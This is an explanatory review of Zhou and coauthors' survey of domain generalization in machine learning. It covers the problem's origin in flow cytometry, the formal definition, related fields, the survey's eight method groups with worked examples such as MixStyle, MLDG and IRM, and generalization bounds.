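# "Domain Generalization: A Survey" by Kaiyang Zhou and coauthors

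## The survey and the problem it defines

Domain generalization (DG) is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from some sources so that it also works on a source it was not trained on. For example, a program that recognizes objects in photographs may also have to recognize them in drawings, and one that reads heart recordings will have to read those of new patients. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will work in such cases, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. A difference between the two distributions is called domain shift, and it usually reduces accuracy.

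*Domain Generalization: A Survey* (2021), by Kaiyang Zhou, Ziwei Liu, Yu Qiao, Tao Xiang and Chen Change Loy, reviews the first ten years of research on domain generalization. Most of the five had worked together before. Zhou did his doctorate under Xiang at the University of Surrey, then joined Liu and Loy at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Some of them also invented methods that the survey covers.

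The survey is a narrative review that describes and sorts published methods. Zhou and coauthors ran no experiments of their own, so when they rank one approach above another, they rely on numbers from the papers they review. For example, they write that several self-supervised tasks (exercises whose answers come from the data itself, such as restoring a shuffled image) work better than one, based on the paper that proposed combining two.

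The survey changed a good deal between versions. Zhou and colleagues posted the first in March 2021 and retitled it *Domain Generalization in Vision* that July. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) cite it under the July title in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a separate survey of the same field. That survey was also first posted in March 2021, so it is hard to credit either alone as the first. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues restored the original title, regrouped the methods, added a section on theory and widened the scope beyond images. An earlier table of datasets covered only vision tasks, while the final one adds speech commands from 1,888 speakers, product reviews, prostate scans from six clinical centres and video-game environments. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* printed the article in its April 2023 issue, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Domain Generalization*,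 but the article's identifier contains the year 2022, which many people give as its date.

### Where the problem came from

Domain generalization was first formalized for a task in medical laboratories. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose leukemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells by hand-drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots. Laboratories handle dozens of these cases a day and keep archives of patients whose cells an expert has already sorted. But the measurements vary from patient to patient, for biological and technical reasons, and a new patient's cells have no labels.

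Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) turned this into a learning problem in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their predictor takes as input both the cell to be labelled and all the unlabelled cells from the same patient. It compares the new cell with labelled cells from the archive, and the new patient's overall distribution of cells with that of each archived patient. Archived cells carry more weight when they come from a patient with a similar distribution.

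Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on 35 people, using 10 for training and 25 for testing. It misclassified 2.29% of the test cells. Pooling all the training patients' data and fitting a single classifier misclassified 2.32%, a difference of three cells in ten thousand. They offered the experiment only as a proof of concept. Pooling closely resembles what researchers now call empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that minimizes the average loss on all the source data together and ignores which source each example came from. ERM was already hard to beat in 2011 and has been the baseline for DG methods ever since.

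Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf introduced the name "domain generalization" two years later in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), which looks for features that stay the same across sources. The predictor that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2011 instead keeps and uses the information about how a patient differs from the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the later paper's aim to the 2011 paper, writing that its original motivation was to learn representations invariant to the differences between sources.

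Computer vision researchers came to a similar worry in a different way. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a "person" classifier on each of six popular image collections and tested every classifier on all six. The one trained on Caltech101 scored 99.6% on Caltech101 and 11.8% on LabelMe. Zhou and colleagues quote these two figures as a fall in accuracy. The example is striking, but it needs two corrections.

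The figures are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a person above images without one. With 50 positive and 1,000 negative test images, a random ranking would score about 5%. LabelMe is much harder than Caltech101. A classifier trained on LabelMe itself scored only 26.6% on it, while a classifier trained on the MSRC collection scored 93.4% on Caltech101. Classifiers trained on the other four collections scored between 11.1% and 15.5% on LabelMe, so the one trained on Caltech101, at 11.8%, did about as well as they did. The drop from 26.6% to 11.8%, a loss of more than half, is a fairer estimate of the damage from domain shift.

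Torralba and Efros's wider results support the same conclusion, though less strikingly. Across six datasets, person classifiers averaged 43.7% when trained and tested on the same dataset and 23.4% when tested on the others. The two trained on PASCAL and ImageNet did better on the other datasets, because those included the easy ones. In a separate test, a simple program correctly identified which of twelve datasets an image came from 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Torralba and Efros saw every dataset as an attempt to represent the same visual world, so they treated the differences as faults in collection rather than as signs of separate domains.

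### The formal definition

Zhou and colleagues define a domain broadly, as any joint probability distribution $P_{XY}$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The distribution determines which inputs and labels occur and how they go together. Two image collections photographed in different ways are therefore two domains, even if their makers didn't intend them to be.

The learner has labelled data from $K$ source domains, with distributions $P^{(1)}_{XY}, \dots, P^{(K)}_{XY}$, no two of them equal. There is also a target domain with distribution $P^{T}_{XY}$, which differs from every source. The task is to choose a function $f$ from inputs to labels, using the source data alone, so that the expected error on the target is as small as possible:

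$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{T}_{XY}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute this quantity during training, since it depends on a distribution from which the learner has no data. ERM minimizes the nearest thing it can compute, the average loss over all $n$ source examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(f(x^{(k)}_i),y^{(k)}_i\big)$$

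The standard benchmark PACS, for example, contains 9,991 images in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). Each image shows a dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house or person. If sketch is the target, the other three styles are the source domains, so $K$ is 3. The learner trains on photos, paintings and cartoons, and receives no sketches until training is over. Each training image comes with the name of its object and, if the method uses it, a domain label giving the style. ERM ignores the style labels and trains one network on all the training images. Other methods use the labels, for instance to find features that do not reveal the style.

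At that point, mostly the look of the inputs has changed. A sketched giraffe has no colour and little texture, but it is still a giraffe. Many DG methods rely on this kind of shift, in which the distribution of inputs $P_X$ changes while the rule linking inputs to labels, $P_{Y|X}$, stays roughly the same. Even so, a network that learned to recognize giraffes by their brown patches will fail on the sketch. In an earlier version of the survey, Zhou and colleagues noted that transfer works better between styles that share visual cues, such as photo and painting, than from photos to quick line drawings. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark with six styles, models usually score lowest when the target is quick drawings.

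The definition doesn't specify how the target relates to the sources, only that they differ. Taken literally, it allows a target in which every dog is labeled "horse", and no method could prepare for that. Blanchard and colleagues had closed this gap in 2011 by assuming that all domains, including the target, are drawn independently from one distribution of domains. Good average performance on past patients is then evidence about future ones. This assumption is natural for patients, who come from a population. It is much harder to say what population the domains photo, painting and cartoon are drawn from, or what we could learn about it from three draws.

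Most research uses several sources, on the argument that a pattern that holds across photos, paintings and cartoons is more likely to hold in sketches than one that holds in photos alone. In single-source DG, $K$ is 1. The learner might train only on photos and be tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Domain labels are then useless, and the problem overlaps with the study of robustness, where researchers train on clean images and test on copies with added noise, blur or fog. A method that needs no domain labels also works with several sources, so Zhou and colleagues treat most single-source methods as general-purpose ones.

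PACS has the same seven classes in every style. In other tasks, the classes differ between domains, which the survey, following earlier work, calls heterogeneous DG. The main example is person re-identification, in which a system matches images of the same pedestrian across different cameras. One common test trains the system on a dataset of 1,501 people and tests it on another of 1,812 different people. A classifier with 1,501 outputs can't identify the new people, so the system compares the internal features of two images to decide whether they show the same person. Zhou and colleagues call this change of classes "label shift", which can mislead because the term usually means a change in how frequent each class is.

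### How it differs from its neighbours

Several other fields also deal with mismatched training and test data, and Zhou and colleagues compare them in a table. The version below replaces their tick marks with words.

| Field | Number of sources | Test distribution | Test classes | Target inputs available to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | one | same as in training | same | no |
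| Multi-task learning | several | same as in training | same | no |
| Transfer learning | one or several | different | different | yes |
| Zero-shot learning | one | different | different | no |
| Domain adaptation | one or several | different | same or different | yes |
| Test-time training | one or several | different | same | a single example or a small batch |
| Domain generalization | one or several | different | same or different | no |

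In ordinary supervised learning, only the examples differ between training and test. Multi-task learning trains on several tasks and tests on the same ones. Transfer learning applies knowledge from earlier tasks to a new one with limited data, often including a few labels. Muandet and colleagues described DG as transfer learning in which the learner knows nothing about the target task during training. Zero-shot learning deals with new classes. For example, a system might use a list of attributes, such as stripes and hooves, to recognize an animal that was not in its training pictures. Zero-shot learning looks close to heterogeneous DG in the table, but DG emphasizes the difficulty of new conditions rather than new classes.

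Domain adaptation (DA) is the problem most closely related to domain generalization. In DA, the learner usually has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. On PACS, these could be labelled photos, paintings and cartoons, and unlabelled sketches. One popular technique trains two networks against each other. The first turns images into features, and the second, a discriminator, predicts from those features whether an image is a sketch. The first network is trained to produce features that make the discriminator fail, so that sketches and photos end up in the same region of feature space and one classifier can work on both.

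DG researchers adopted this technique and many others like it. Without sketches to train on, however, the discriminator can only learn to tell photos, paintings and cartoons apart. The first network learns features that hide those differences, but the same features may not hide the difference between all three and a sketch. Zhou and colleagues argue that features that are invariant across the sources should also be robust to an unseen target. This is an assumption in DG, whereas training in DA acts directly on the gap between source and target.

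Domain adaptation (DA) typically performs better than domain generalization (DG), as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They favor DG for practical reasons. DA has to be repeated for every new domain, while a DG model is trained once and then used across domains. Target data may also be unavailable during training. A hospital cannot collect samples from its future patients, and a car maker cannot film every street in every kind of weather. These arguments are much weaker where unlabelled target data is easy to collect and the target rarely changes, and there DA looks like the better choice.

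Test-time training is harder to separate from DG. The model trains on the sources alone, as in DG, but once in use it adjusts its weights to new inputs before making predictions on them. Since these inputs have no labels, the adjustment needs a task whose answers can be generated from the inputs themselves. Given a batch of sketches, for example, the network might rotate them, train for a few steps to predict the rotation, and then identify the animals. This shares the practical advantage of DG, since nobody has to gather sketches in advance. But the model learns from target data, which is ruled out by both the definition of DG and its usual test procedure, where the trained model is applied to the target without adaptation.

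Every model receives target inputs when it makes a prediction, but methods differ in how much they use them. Some methods that the survey counts as DG train a separate branch of the network for each source, then rely more on the branch whose source most resembles the test image. This adapts the model to the target without changing any weights. The 2011 method uses more target data, because it needs the new patient's entire sample, at least 10,000 cells, before it classifies any of them. Blanchard and colleagues credit the method's small advantage to this adaptation. Judged by the last column of the table alone, their paper would not count as domain generalization, even though it founded the field.

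A later paper from the same group (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem with a looser definition, which requires only that no *labelled* data exist for the future task. This is reasonable for blood samples, where all the cells arrive together and can be analysed together. It suits a car less well, because the car has to interpret the first snowy frame before it has a second. When methods are compared, one that uses a whole batch of target inputs has an advantage over one that handles each image alone. If a table of scores mixes the two, readers may mistake the benefit of seeing more target data for a better method.

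### Out-of-distribution detection

The table has no row for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing that an input falls outside a model's training distribution so that the system can reject it or call for help. This omission can confuse readers because Zhou and colleagues describe the aim of DG as "OOD generalization", and the two tasks can require opposite responses to the same image.

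For the PACS model trained on photos, paintings and cartoons, a sketch of a giraffe and a photo of a bicycle are both out of distribution. The model should label the sketch "giraffe" but reject the bicycle, because none of its seven labels fits. A plain DG classifier cannot reject an input, so it will give the bicycle one of the seven labels, such as "guitar" or "horse". A detector that flags everything unlike the training data will wrongly reject the sketch.

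Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look, while semantic shift is a change in what they are. Zhou and Liu discuss the distinction at length in another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, written with Yang and Li. Research on "full-spectrum" OOD detection tests whether a detector can accept familiar classes in an unfamiliar style and still reject unfamiliar classes. This is harder than the usual task, because a score that measures only how strange an image looks will be high for both the sketch and the bicycle.

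The DG survey touches on unknown classes mainly through open domain generalization, where a model must recognize known classes in a new domain and reject all others. The method it describes rejects any input for which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. An unfamiliar style can lower confidence too, so a threshold strict enough to reject a bicycle (an unknown class) may also reject some giraffes (a known class) in that style.

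## How the survey sorts the methods

Zhou and colleagues sort the methods into eight groups: domain alignment, meta-learning, data augmentation, ensemble learning, self-supervised learning, disentangled representations, regularization strategies and reinforcement learning. The groups overlap, and one system can combine several. The survey's table of methods shows which kinds need domain labels. Someone with a single source domain, or with images whose domains nobody recorded, can use only the methods that work without domain labels.

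### Domain alignment

Most methods belong to the domain alignment group. They train a network to classify and also to give its internal features the same distribution in every source domain. On PACS, photos, paintings and cartoons of dogs should all produce similar features, in the hope that sketches of dogs will too. Training has to compare the source domains with each other, so it needs domain labels.

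What to align depends on how one splits up the joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y|X)\,P(X)=P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

Many methods align $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs, and assume that $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. Drawing on research into causality, Zhou and colleagues point out that this assumption is valid only when the input causes the label. A doctor who outlines a tumour on a scan works from the image, so the image causes the label. A new scanner changes the images, but the rule for outlining tumours can stay the same. With handwritten digits, the writer chooses a digit and then writes it, so the label causes the image. A change in $P(X)$ may then come with a change in $P(Y|X)$, and aligning only the inputs can do harm.

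Suppose half the images in one source show dogs, but only a tenth in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them will label the same share of images "dog" in both, so its error rates in the two sources must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Some methods therefore align $P(X|Y)$, so that dogs match dogs and horses match horses. This also makes $P(Y|X)$ match if each class makes up the same share of every domain. Another approach aligns $P(Y|X)$ directly, by making the predicted probabilities for images of the same class agree across domains.

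There are also several ways to measure the mismatch. The simplest compare means and variances. Contrastive methods pull together images of the same class from different domains and push different classes apart. A more general measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which maps each feature vector $z$ to a point $\phi(z)$ in a much larger space $\mathcal{H}$ and measures the distance between the two domains' average points:

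$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\phi(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\phi(w)]\big\|^2_{\mathcal{H}}$$

Nobody has to compute $\phi$ itself. A kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,w)]+\mathbb{E}[k(w,w')]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from $Q$. If $P$ is photos and $Q$ is cartoons, the MMD is large when images of the same kind resemble each other more than photos resemble cartoons. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training minimizes the original loss plus the MMD between sources.

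Adversarial methods replace the formula with a second network, the discriminator from domain adaptation, which now has to name the source domain. Let $g$ turn images into features, $f$ turn features into labels, and $d_k$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to domain $k$. Training then solves

$$\min_{g,f}\,\max_{d}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{(k)}_{XY}}\big[\ell(f(g(x)),y)+\lambda\log d_k(g(x))\big]$$

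The discriminator raises the second term by identifying domains correctly, and $g$ lowers it by removing the clues the discriminator uses. With three sources of equal size and no clues left, the discriminator's best prediction is a probability of one third for each. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to classification. Many programs alternate between updating the discriminator and updating $g$. A gradient-reversal layer allows both updates in one step by flipping the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches $g$.

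Zhou and colleagues consider alignment weak because it acts only on the source domains, whereas the theory that supports it in domain adaptation assumes access to the target domain.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning methods simulate the test during training. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to DG with a method called MLDG. At each step, MLDG splits the source domains into a meta-source group and a meta-target group. If sketch is the real target, photos and cartoons might be the meta-source domains and paintings the meta-target. MLDG makes a trial update that improves the network on photos and cartoons, then measures the updated network's loss on paintings. Later steps use other splits.

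Write $\Theta$ for the network's weights, $F$ for the loss on the meta-source domains and $G$ for the loss on the meta-target. The objective has two levels, because $G$ depends on the outcome of a training step on $F$:

$$\min_{\Theta}\;F(\Theta)+\beta\,G\big(\Theta-\alpha F'(\Theta)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step and $\beta$ the weight of the rehearsed test. ERM would minimize the losses on all three sources without the trial step. Li and colleagues show what the step adds by expanding the second term to first order:

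$$F(\Theta)+\beta\,G(\Theta)-\alpha\beta\,F'(\Theta)\cdot G'(\Theta)$$

The first two terms are ordinary training on all the source domains. The last term favors weights at which the two gradients point the same way, so that a change that helps with photos and cartoons also helps with paintings. Without this term, training can make progress on whichever domain is easiest. The hope is that changes that help with several styles will also help with an unseen one.

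MLDG adapts MAML, a method that trains a network so that a few examples of a new task are enough to fine-tune it. DG provides no such examples, so MLDG trains the network to perform well without fine-tuning. It adds no parameters and works with any architecture. Later methods apply meta-learning to only part of the network, such as its normalization layers, or use it to learn a regularizer. By 2024, the group was large enough for its own survey, *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*.

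Splitting by domain requires domain labels and at least two sources. The objective also contains the gradient $F'$, so minimizing it requires second derivatives, which take considerable time and memory to compute in large networks. Zhou and colleagues add that meta-learning shares the main weakness of alignment, since it trains the model only on shifts that already exist between the sources. This training is too easy if the sources are all alike.

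### Data augmentation

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training data. From an image $x$ with label $y$, it makes a new pair $(A(x),y)$, where $A$ changes the image but should keep the label correct. If the altered images cover some of the ways a new domain might differ, that domain will differ less from the training data. The survey describes four families of augmentation methods.

The oldest method uses ordinary image transformations, such as changes to brightness, contrast or orientation. These need no domain labels and work well on medical scans, because images from different scanners vary in much the same ways. However, someone has to choose transformations that suit the task. For example, turning images upside down is fine for photos of dogs but not for digits, because a 6 becomes a 9.

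Methods in the second family use adversarial gradients. They calculate which small changes to the pixels would most confuse a classifier, then train on the changed image. Domain labels are necessary only if the classifier predicts the domain rather than the object. Zhou and colleagues report the criticisms that the changes are nearly invisible, unlike the difference between a photo and a sketch, and that the extra pass through the network roughly doubles the computation.

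Model-based augmentation uses one network to make training images for another. The simplest method distorts each image's colours by passing it through a layer of random weights, and it needs no domain labels. Other methods redraw a photo in the style of a cartoon, or train a generator to make images as different as possible from the source domains. Learned generators usually need domain labels, and their images often still look like the sources. For example, a generator trained on PACS can vary the style of a giraffe but has no examples from which to learn a new camera angle.

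Feature-based augmentation changes the network's internal features instead of the image, which is much cheaper. Its main example is MixStyle, which four researchers, three of them also authors of the survey, introduced in a paper of their own (Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*). An image network contains many channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly some pattern appears at each place. In the early layers, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel mostly reflect style, such as colour and texture. MixStyle removes an image's own values and substitutes a blend of its values and those of another image, $\tilde{x}$:

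$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x)=\gamma_{mix}\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta_{mix}$$

$$\gamma_{mix}=\lambda\,\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde{x}),\qquad \beta_{mix}=\lambda\,\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde{x})$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and deviation 1 for a photo of a dog, and mean 6 and deviation 3 for a cartoon of a house. With $\lambda=0.75$, the mixed mean is $0.75\times2+0.25\times6=3$ and the mixed deviation is $0.75\times1+0.25\times3=1.5$. A value of 3 in the photo's channel is one deviation above the photo's mean, so it becomes $3+1.5=4.5$, one deviation above the mixed mean. The pattern of high and low values stays the same, and the label is still "dog".

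A weight of 0.75 is unusual because MixStyle draws $\lambda$ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which gives a value below 0.1 or above 0.9 about four times in five. Most draws either barely change the style or replace nearly all of it. The module is active in half of the training passes and never during testing.

An experiment on PACS supports the idea that the early layers encode style. Adding the module after each of the first three of the network's four blocks raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8%. Adding it after the fourth block as well lowered accuracy to 75.6%, below that of the network without the module. By the fourth block, the features mainly carry information about the label, so mixing them damages information the classifier needs.

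The survey's table marks feature-based augmentation as needing domain labels, which is too strict for MixStyle. MixStyle reached 82.8% accuracy without them by pairing images at random, and using domain labels to pair images from different domains raised this only to 83.7%. A follow-up paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), also mixes in unlabelled images, using the network's own predictions as their labels.

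### The other five groups

Ensemble learning combines several models, on the theory that a new domain may resemble a mixture of the sources. One common design gives each source its own branch of a network. The branches share their early layers, and the system either averages their predictions or favours the branch for the closest source. Another design shares everything except the normalization layers, which keep separate means and variances for each source. Both designs need domain labels.

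Two other kinds of ensemble are exemplar classifiers and weight averaging. Exemplar classifiers, which predate deep learning, each learn to separate one positive example from all the negative ones, and the most confident of them classify a new image. Weight averaging takes the weights of a single network at several moments in training and uses their average. Zhou and colleagues identify the extra computation as the weakness of ensembles, but weight averaging largely avoids this because it trains and runs only one network.

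Self-supervised methods train the network on an extra task that needs no domain labels, such as restoring a shuffled image. Features that help with both this task and classification may depend less on the quirks of one source domain. But the task has to fit the problem. A network trained to detect rotation, for example, learns features that change with rotation, which is harmful if the new domain contains rotated objects. Zhou and colleagues noted that researchers had tested these methods only on object recognition.

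Learning disentangled representations means separating what the domains share from what is particular to each. An early method from before deep learning, which Wang and colleagues describe, writes the classifier for domain $i$ as

$$\mathbf{w}_i=\mathbf{w}_0+\Delta_i$$

The model uses the shared part $\mathbf{w}_0$ on the new domain and discards the domain-specific part $\Delta_i$. Other methods train a generative model that stores the class, the domain and everything else about an image in separate sets of variables. Both approaches are less restrictive than alignment because they let some features differ between domains, but they still need domain labels. Zhou and colleagues name no weakness here, but one obvious risk is that a cue shared by three source domains ends up in $\mathbf{w}_0$ even though the fourth domain lacks it.

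Regularization strategies discourage the network from relying on easy cues. Self-challenging training, for example, repeatedly blocks the features that contribute most to the current predictions, which forces the network to use others. If brown patches are enough to recognize a giraffe in photos and paintings, blocking them forces the network to use the neck and legs. The technique needs no domain labels and combines easily with alignment or augmentation. Zhou and colleagues again name no weakness, but the program cannot distinguish a shortcut from the best clue to the object when it blocks a feature.

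In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment, and the new domain is a new environment. In their MixStyle experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a program on 500 levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character collects coins and avoids obstacles, and tested it on unseen levels. They paired images at random because the domains in such a game are hard to define. Most methods in this group apply augmentation or self-supervision to reinforcement learning, so they share the strengths and weaknesses that the survey has already described for those approaches. One well-known technique, domain randomization, varies the textures, lighting and camera positions in a simulator so that a robot's vision system will also work in the real world.

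### From eleven groups to eight

The first preprint had eleven groups. Network architecture, invariant risk minimization, side information and transfer learning are no longer groups in the published table, and reinforcement learning is a new one.

The architecture group included networks with instance normalization, which subtracts each image's channel means and divides by its channel standard deviations. MixStyle starts with the same step, then applies a new style. Instance normalization removes differences in contrast and colour between domains, but Zhou and colleagues found no general rule for where in a network to put it. Methods with side information use extra labels, such as attributes or object outlines. The transfer-learning group covered ways to train on synthetic images without losing what a network had already learned from real ones. The published survey moves side information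 and transfer learning to its list of future directions.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the most surprising omission. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Alignment methods make the features look alike across domains. IRM instead looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every source at once:

$$\min_{g,f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}R_i(f\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\in\arg\min_{f'}R_i(f'\circ g)\ \text{ for every } i$$

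Here $R_i$ is the average loss in source $i$. Suppose that the background of a photo indicates the right animal 95% of the time in one source and 80% in another of equal size, while the animal's shape does so 85% of the time in both. On the pooled data the background is the better clue, at 87.5%, so ERM will rely on it. But the right level of confidence in the background differs between the two sources, so no single classifier that uses it is optimal in both, whereas a single classifier based on shape is. IRM should therefore use the shape and ignore the background, which might be completely misleading in a third domain.

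The exact problem is very hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimization of its own. In practice, researchers fix the classifier as multiplication by 1 and add a penalty:

$$\min_{g}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R_i(g)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{f}R_i(f\circ g)\big|_{f=1}\big\|^2\Big)$$

If scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some source, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. The penalty needs domain labels because each source has its own term. The original paper also proved, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) restates, that with linear models and sufficiently varied sources, the solution remains invariant in unseen domains. Deep networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not cover the usual applications. Even so, IRM was already attracting considerable follow-up work in 2021, which someone who knows the field only from the published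 survey would miss.

### Three classes instead

Wang and colleagues use only three classes in their survey. Data manipulation changes the training data, representation learning changes the features, and learning strategy changes the training procedure. Most of the eight groups in "Domain Generalization: A Survey" fit into one of these classes.

| Group in Zhou and colleagues | Class in Wang and colleagues | Differences in detail |
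|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | data manipulation | MixStyle counts as data generation |
| Domain alignment | representation learning | also includes instance normalization and IRM |
| Disentangled representations | representation learning | also includes exemplar classifiers, an ensemble method for Zhou |
| Meta-learning | learning strategy | none |
| Ensemble learning | learning strategy | weight averaging falls under "other" strategies |
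| Self-supervised learning | learning strategy | none |
| Regularization strategies | learning strategy | self-challenging training falls under gradient operations |
| Reinforcement learning | none | appears only as an application |

The three classes are easier to use when building a system, because each corresponds to a place where an engineer can intervene and it is natural to pick one method from each. They also have room for IRM beside the alignment methods, which makes it easy to see how it resembles them and how it differs. But "learning strategy" is close to a catch-all. An ensemble of classifiers and a jigsaw exercise have little in common except that neither fits the other two classes. Wang and colleagues' first version divided this class into ensembles, meta-learning and "others", and a later version split off several more subclasses. One of these is distributionally robust optimization,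 which has no group among Zhou's eight. It trains for the worst case, such as the source with the highest loss, rather than the average.

Zhou's finer division separates different mechanisms, and its column on domain labels shows which methods need them. The grouping is less consistent, though, because seven of the groups are techniques, while the eighth, reinforcement learning, is a kind of problem to which several of those techniques apply.

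Neither scheme shows how closely some methods in different groups resemble each other. Wang and colleagues describe a gradient-matching method that trains the network to increase the sum of the gradient products $G_i\cdot G_j$ over all pairs of domains. They place it under gradient operations and MLDG under meta-learning. Yet Li and colleagues' expansion of the MLDG objective contains almost the same product, $F'\cdot G'$, so to a first approximation both methods train the network to increase the same quantity.

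## What theory and benchmark experiments show

Domain alignment came to DG from domain adaptation, along with an error bound that Shai Ben-David and coauthors published in 2010. For a classifier $h$, a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$, it reads

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the source and target domains. The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers the system could learn, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that one classifier could achieve on both domains. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it captures whether the same classifier can work on both.

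Suppose a network mislabels 4% of photos, paintings and cartoons, the middle term for sketches is 0.20, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The network will then mislabel at most 29% of sketches. In domain adaptation, researchers can estimate the middle term from unlabelled sketches and train the network to reduce it. In DG they have no sketches, so the term could be anything from 0 to 1, however closely alignment matches the sources to each other.

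A measurable distance between training and test data may still be of little use. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which training and test images differ only in one pixel, which has one value in every training image and the opposite value in every test image. A classifier that looks only at this pixel separates the two sets perfectly, so the distance is at its maximum and the bound on test error is useless. Yet any classifier that ignores the pixel will do as well on the test images as on the training images.

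### Guarantees under extra assumptions

A guarantee for DG therefore has to restrict which target domains can occur. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call the unrestricted problem infeasible, and their bound requires every domain to be close to a common reference distribution.

The oldest restriction is the one Blanchard and colleagues made in 2011, that all domains come independently from one distribution of domains. Domains then play the part that single examples play in ordinary learning. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, used this assumption to prove a bound for a broad range of models, including neural networks. With $n$ source domains and $m$ examples from each, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

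$$L(f)\le\hat{L}(f)+2\mathcal{R}_{mn}+2\mathcal{R}_{n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$L(f)$ is the expected error on a new domain, and $\hat{L}(f)$ is the average error on the training data. The two $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure model complexity, meaning how well the available models could fit random labels. The square-root terms account for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. More images per domain shrink the terms that contain $mn$, but only more domains shrink the other two, which fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

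With three source domains and 90% confidence, the last term alone is about 2.35, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It takes 17 domains to bring that term below 1 and about 1,660 to bring it down to 0.1. Upper bounds are often loose. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), a rewritten version of the paper, replaces the two square roots with a single term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows. But the complexity term for domains remains, and halving it still takes about four times as many domains.

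Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, proved that in the hardest cases any algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ training domains to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error, even with unlimited data from each. They also trained nine methods on coloured digits. Colour was a useful clue in the training domains but useless in the test domain, and random changes to a quarter of the labels limited accuracy to 75%. ERM scored 67.0% with four training domains, 71.8% with eight and 74.4% with 192. At 192 domains the meta-learning method MLDG was only 0.2 points ahead of ERM, so adding domains helped far more than changing the method.

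In the other 2021 survey of the field, Wang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the bound that Blanchard and colleagues proved. They take it as a sign that domain information helps, because the bound is looser when all the examples are treated as one domain. But a looser bound on the error does not mean that the error is higher. ERM also benefits from having several domains, even though it ignores the domain labels.

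Another restriction is that the target must be a mixture of the sources. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, proved that if no two sources are further apart than some distance, no two mixtures of them are either. This justifies alignment for a test set that is, say, half photos and half cartoons, but sketches are not a mixture of photos, paintings and cartoons. For such a target, a bound has to add the target's distance to a mixture, which depends on the unknown target, as *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) acknowledges. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, proved that for targets that only reweight the source groups, ERM, possibly with some added noise, already has the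 best worst-case performance.

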